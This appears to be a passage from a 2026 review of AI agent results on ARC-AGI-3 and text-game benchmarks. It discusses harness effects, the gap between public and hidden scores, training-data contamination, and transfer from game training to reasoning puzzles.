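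*AI for Games in the Foundation Model Era* (2026) lists later scores with the standard harness. ARC Prize's *Results* lists higher scores for the same models without naming the harness, but these presumably come from the adapters. For GPT-6.2 Astra, Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, confirms this. The best scores on the semi-private games are:

| Model | Month in 2026 | Standard harness | Provider's adapter |
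|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | March | 0.50% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | 7.78% | – |
| Claude Opus 5 | July | 30.16% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November | 81.17% | 97.72% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | November | 65.12% | 99.09% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November | 70.31% | 100.00% |

The adapter is a small change compared with the harnesses that models built for themselves. In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reported that preserving the reasoning and compressing the conversation tripled GPT-5.6 Sol's score. Somebody may have chosen these settings because they worked on ARC-AGI-3, but two settings can contain very little information about particular games, which may be why they also helped on games that OpenAI's developers could not inspect.

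For GPT-6 Astra, the choice of harness mattered more than how long the model reasoned. Its score ranged from 17.5% to 62.7% with the standard harness, depending on the reasoning effort, but was at least 96.7% at every setting with the adapter, including the one with no extra reasoning. ARC Prize also found that Astra, at maximum effort with the adapter, needed fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels, so it did not succeed by trying actions until something worked.

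These scores are strong evidence that a language-model agent can learn unfamiliar games as it plays them, but they do not show how the models acquired this ability. The companies changed the models' weights between March and November and may have trained the models on many similar games. Astra's 19 wins out of 21 on DiG-bench with a basic harness suggest that the skill extends beyond one format. DiG-bench appeared in August, shortly before OpenAI released Astra, so its games had little time to enter the training data.

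The competition on the fully private games gives further evidence, since entries run offline and no company's server receives the games. Faisal reports that the Tufa Labs team won with 72.56%. The team built its agent for ARC-AGI-3, so the score measures performance on new games in a familiar format.

### Why public and hidden scores differ

The same model often scores higher on the public games than on the hidden ones. GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, scored 13.33% on the public set and 7.78% on the semi-private set, according to Zeng and colleagues' post *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (2026). The 5.6-point difference is not necessarily a generalization gap.

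But the two sets do not come from the same distribution. The designers made the hidden games harder for both people and machines and gave them mechanics that rarely appear in the public ones. A model that had never encountered any of the games would probably still score lower on the hidden set. The difference in scores therefore combines overfitting to the public games with the effect of a changed distribution, and the two scores alone are not enough to separate them.

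Comparing the agent with human players solves only part of the problem. The score adjusts for the number of actions people needed, but some rules may be easy for people to guess and hard for a language model.

A cleaner test needs new games that are as difficult as the public ones. *Continual-ARC* (2026) comes close to this. Agents running on Claude Opus 5.5 wrote 28 games in the same format, designed to differ from the public ones. The researchers kept 25, on which Moonshot AI's Kimi solved 28% of levels, the same share as on the public games. GLM-5.3 Flash, which was not used in the selection, solved 43% of levels in the new games and 40% in the public ones, so it showed no sign of an advantage on the public games.

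A leak of the public games that helped both models equally would not show up in GLM's scores. If Kimi had seen those games in training, its results on them would be too high, and new games that matched those results would be too easy. The estimates are also noisy. When the researchers ran Kimi on Moonshot's own servers, it solved 27% of the new levels and 33% of the public ones, a difference of about one standard error.

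### Public games in development and training data

Developers use the public games to improve their harnesses, which makes high scores on these games hard to interpret. *Executable World Models for ARC-AGI-3 in the Era of Coding Agents* (2026) describes a harness developed mostly on a single public game. It reports results on all 25 public games but states that only the private set can directly test how well the approach generalizes. The developer who placed third in the competition's first interim prizes said that tests on the public games were an unreliable guide to the leaderboard (ARC Prize, 2026).

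By the summer, several harnesses had scored 100% on the public set. *AI for Games in the Foundation Model Era* describes one, Kepler, which was developed on the same games and got its perfect score from final replays. Its author also reported an earlier perfect run that was invalid because the games' source code had leaked to the agent. For Schema's first published result, Zeng and colleagues reran low-scoring games with a stronger model and kept the higher score for each. That rule favours lucky runs, although their later score of 99.2% used one model throughout.

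The public games may also have entered the models' training data. The foundation published them in March 2026, and by the time of its analysis of GPT-5.5, people and programs had played more than a million games. Descriptions, solutions and recordings could end up in the text that companies use to train new models. *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification* (2026) notes that two of the models it tested came out after the games. The experimenters hid the names of the benchmark and the games, but a model could still recognise a game from how it looks or responds to moves.

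A similar leak probably happened with the foundation's earlier puzzles, in which numbers stand for colours. *ARC-AGI-3* describes a test in which Google's Gemini 3 used the correct colours in its reasoning, although the instructions mentioned neither the colours nor the benchmark. This is good evidence that the model had seen such puzzles in training. Familiarity with the format could have made the hidden puzzles easier, though the test does not show that the model had memorised them.

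For these reasons the foundation leaves public-game results off its official leaderboard. The ARC-AGI-3 scores on ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* come from the public set, and developers report them without verification.

### Training the weights on text games

*GlyphBench* (Creus Castanyer, Côté and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when reinforcement learning changes the model's weights and the experimenter knows exactly which games the model trained on. The benchmark has more than 360 tasks, including versions of Procgen and Atari games. It draws each screen as a grid of text symbols with a legend, so a language model can read objects' positions directly.

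The researchers trained Qwen3.5-4B, a small language model, on 100 of these tasks for 100 updates of 1,024 episodes each. On new seeds, the average return, which can range from −1 to 1, rose from 0.012 before training to 0.319 after it. The new seeds belonged to the same 100 tasks, so this result, like a test on held-out mazes, does not measure transfer to new games.

To test for wider transfer, the researchers used 3,100 problems from Reasoning Gym, a collection of puzzles in subjects such as algebra and geometry. They also trained the same model on mathematics or programming for comparison:

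| Training | Accuracy on Reasoning Gym |
|---|---|
| None beyond the original model | 56.04% |
| 100 programming problems | 58.98% |
| 100 mathematics problems | 62.29% |
| 100 text games | 63.48% |

Training on games raised the model's score on the puzzles by 7.4 percentage points, even though the puzzles require a single answer, not a sequence of moves. This is clear evidence that what a model learns in games can help with other tasks. The 1.19-point advantage over training on mathematics is less certain. Its 95% interval runs from 0.38 to 2.02 but reflects only the choice of test problems, so a second training run could put mathematics ahead.

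The comparison may also favour games, because a mathematics problem stays the same each time the model practises it, so it is easier to memorise than a game with many seeds. A fairer comparison would use mathematics problems that also change with a seed.

The evidence of transfer was inconclusive on MathArena, which uses problems from mathematics competitions, and on SWE-bench, which uses bugs from real software.
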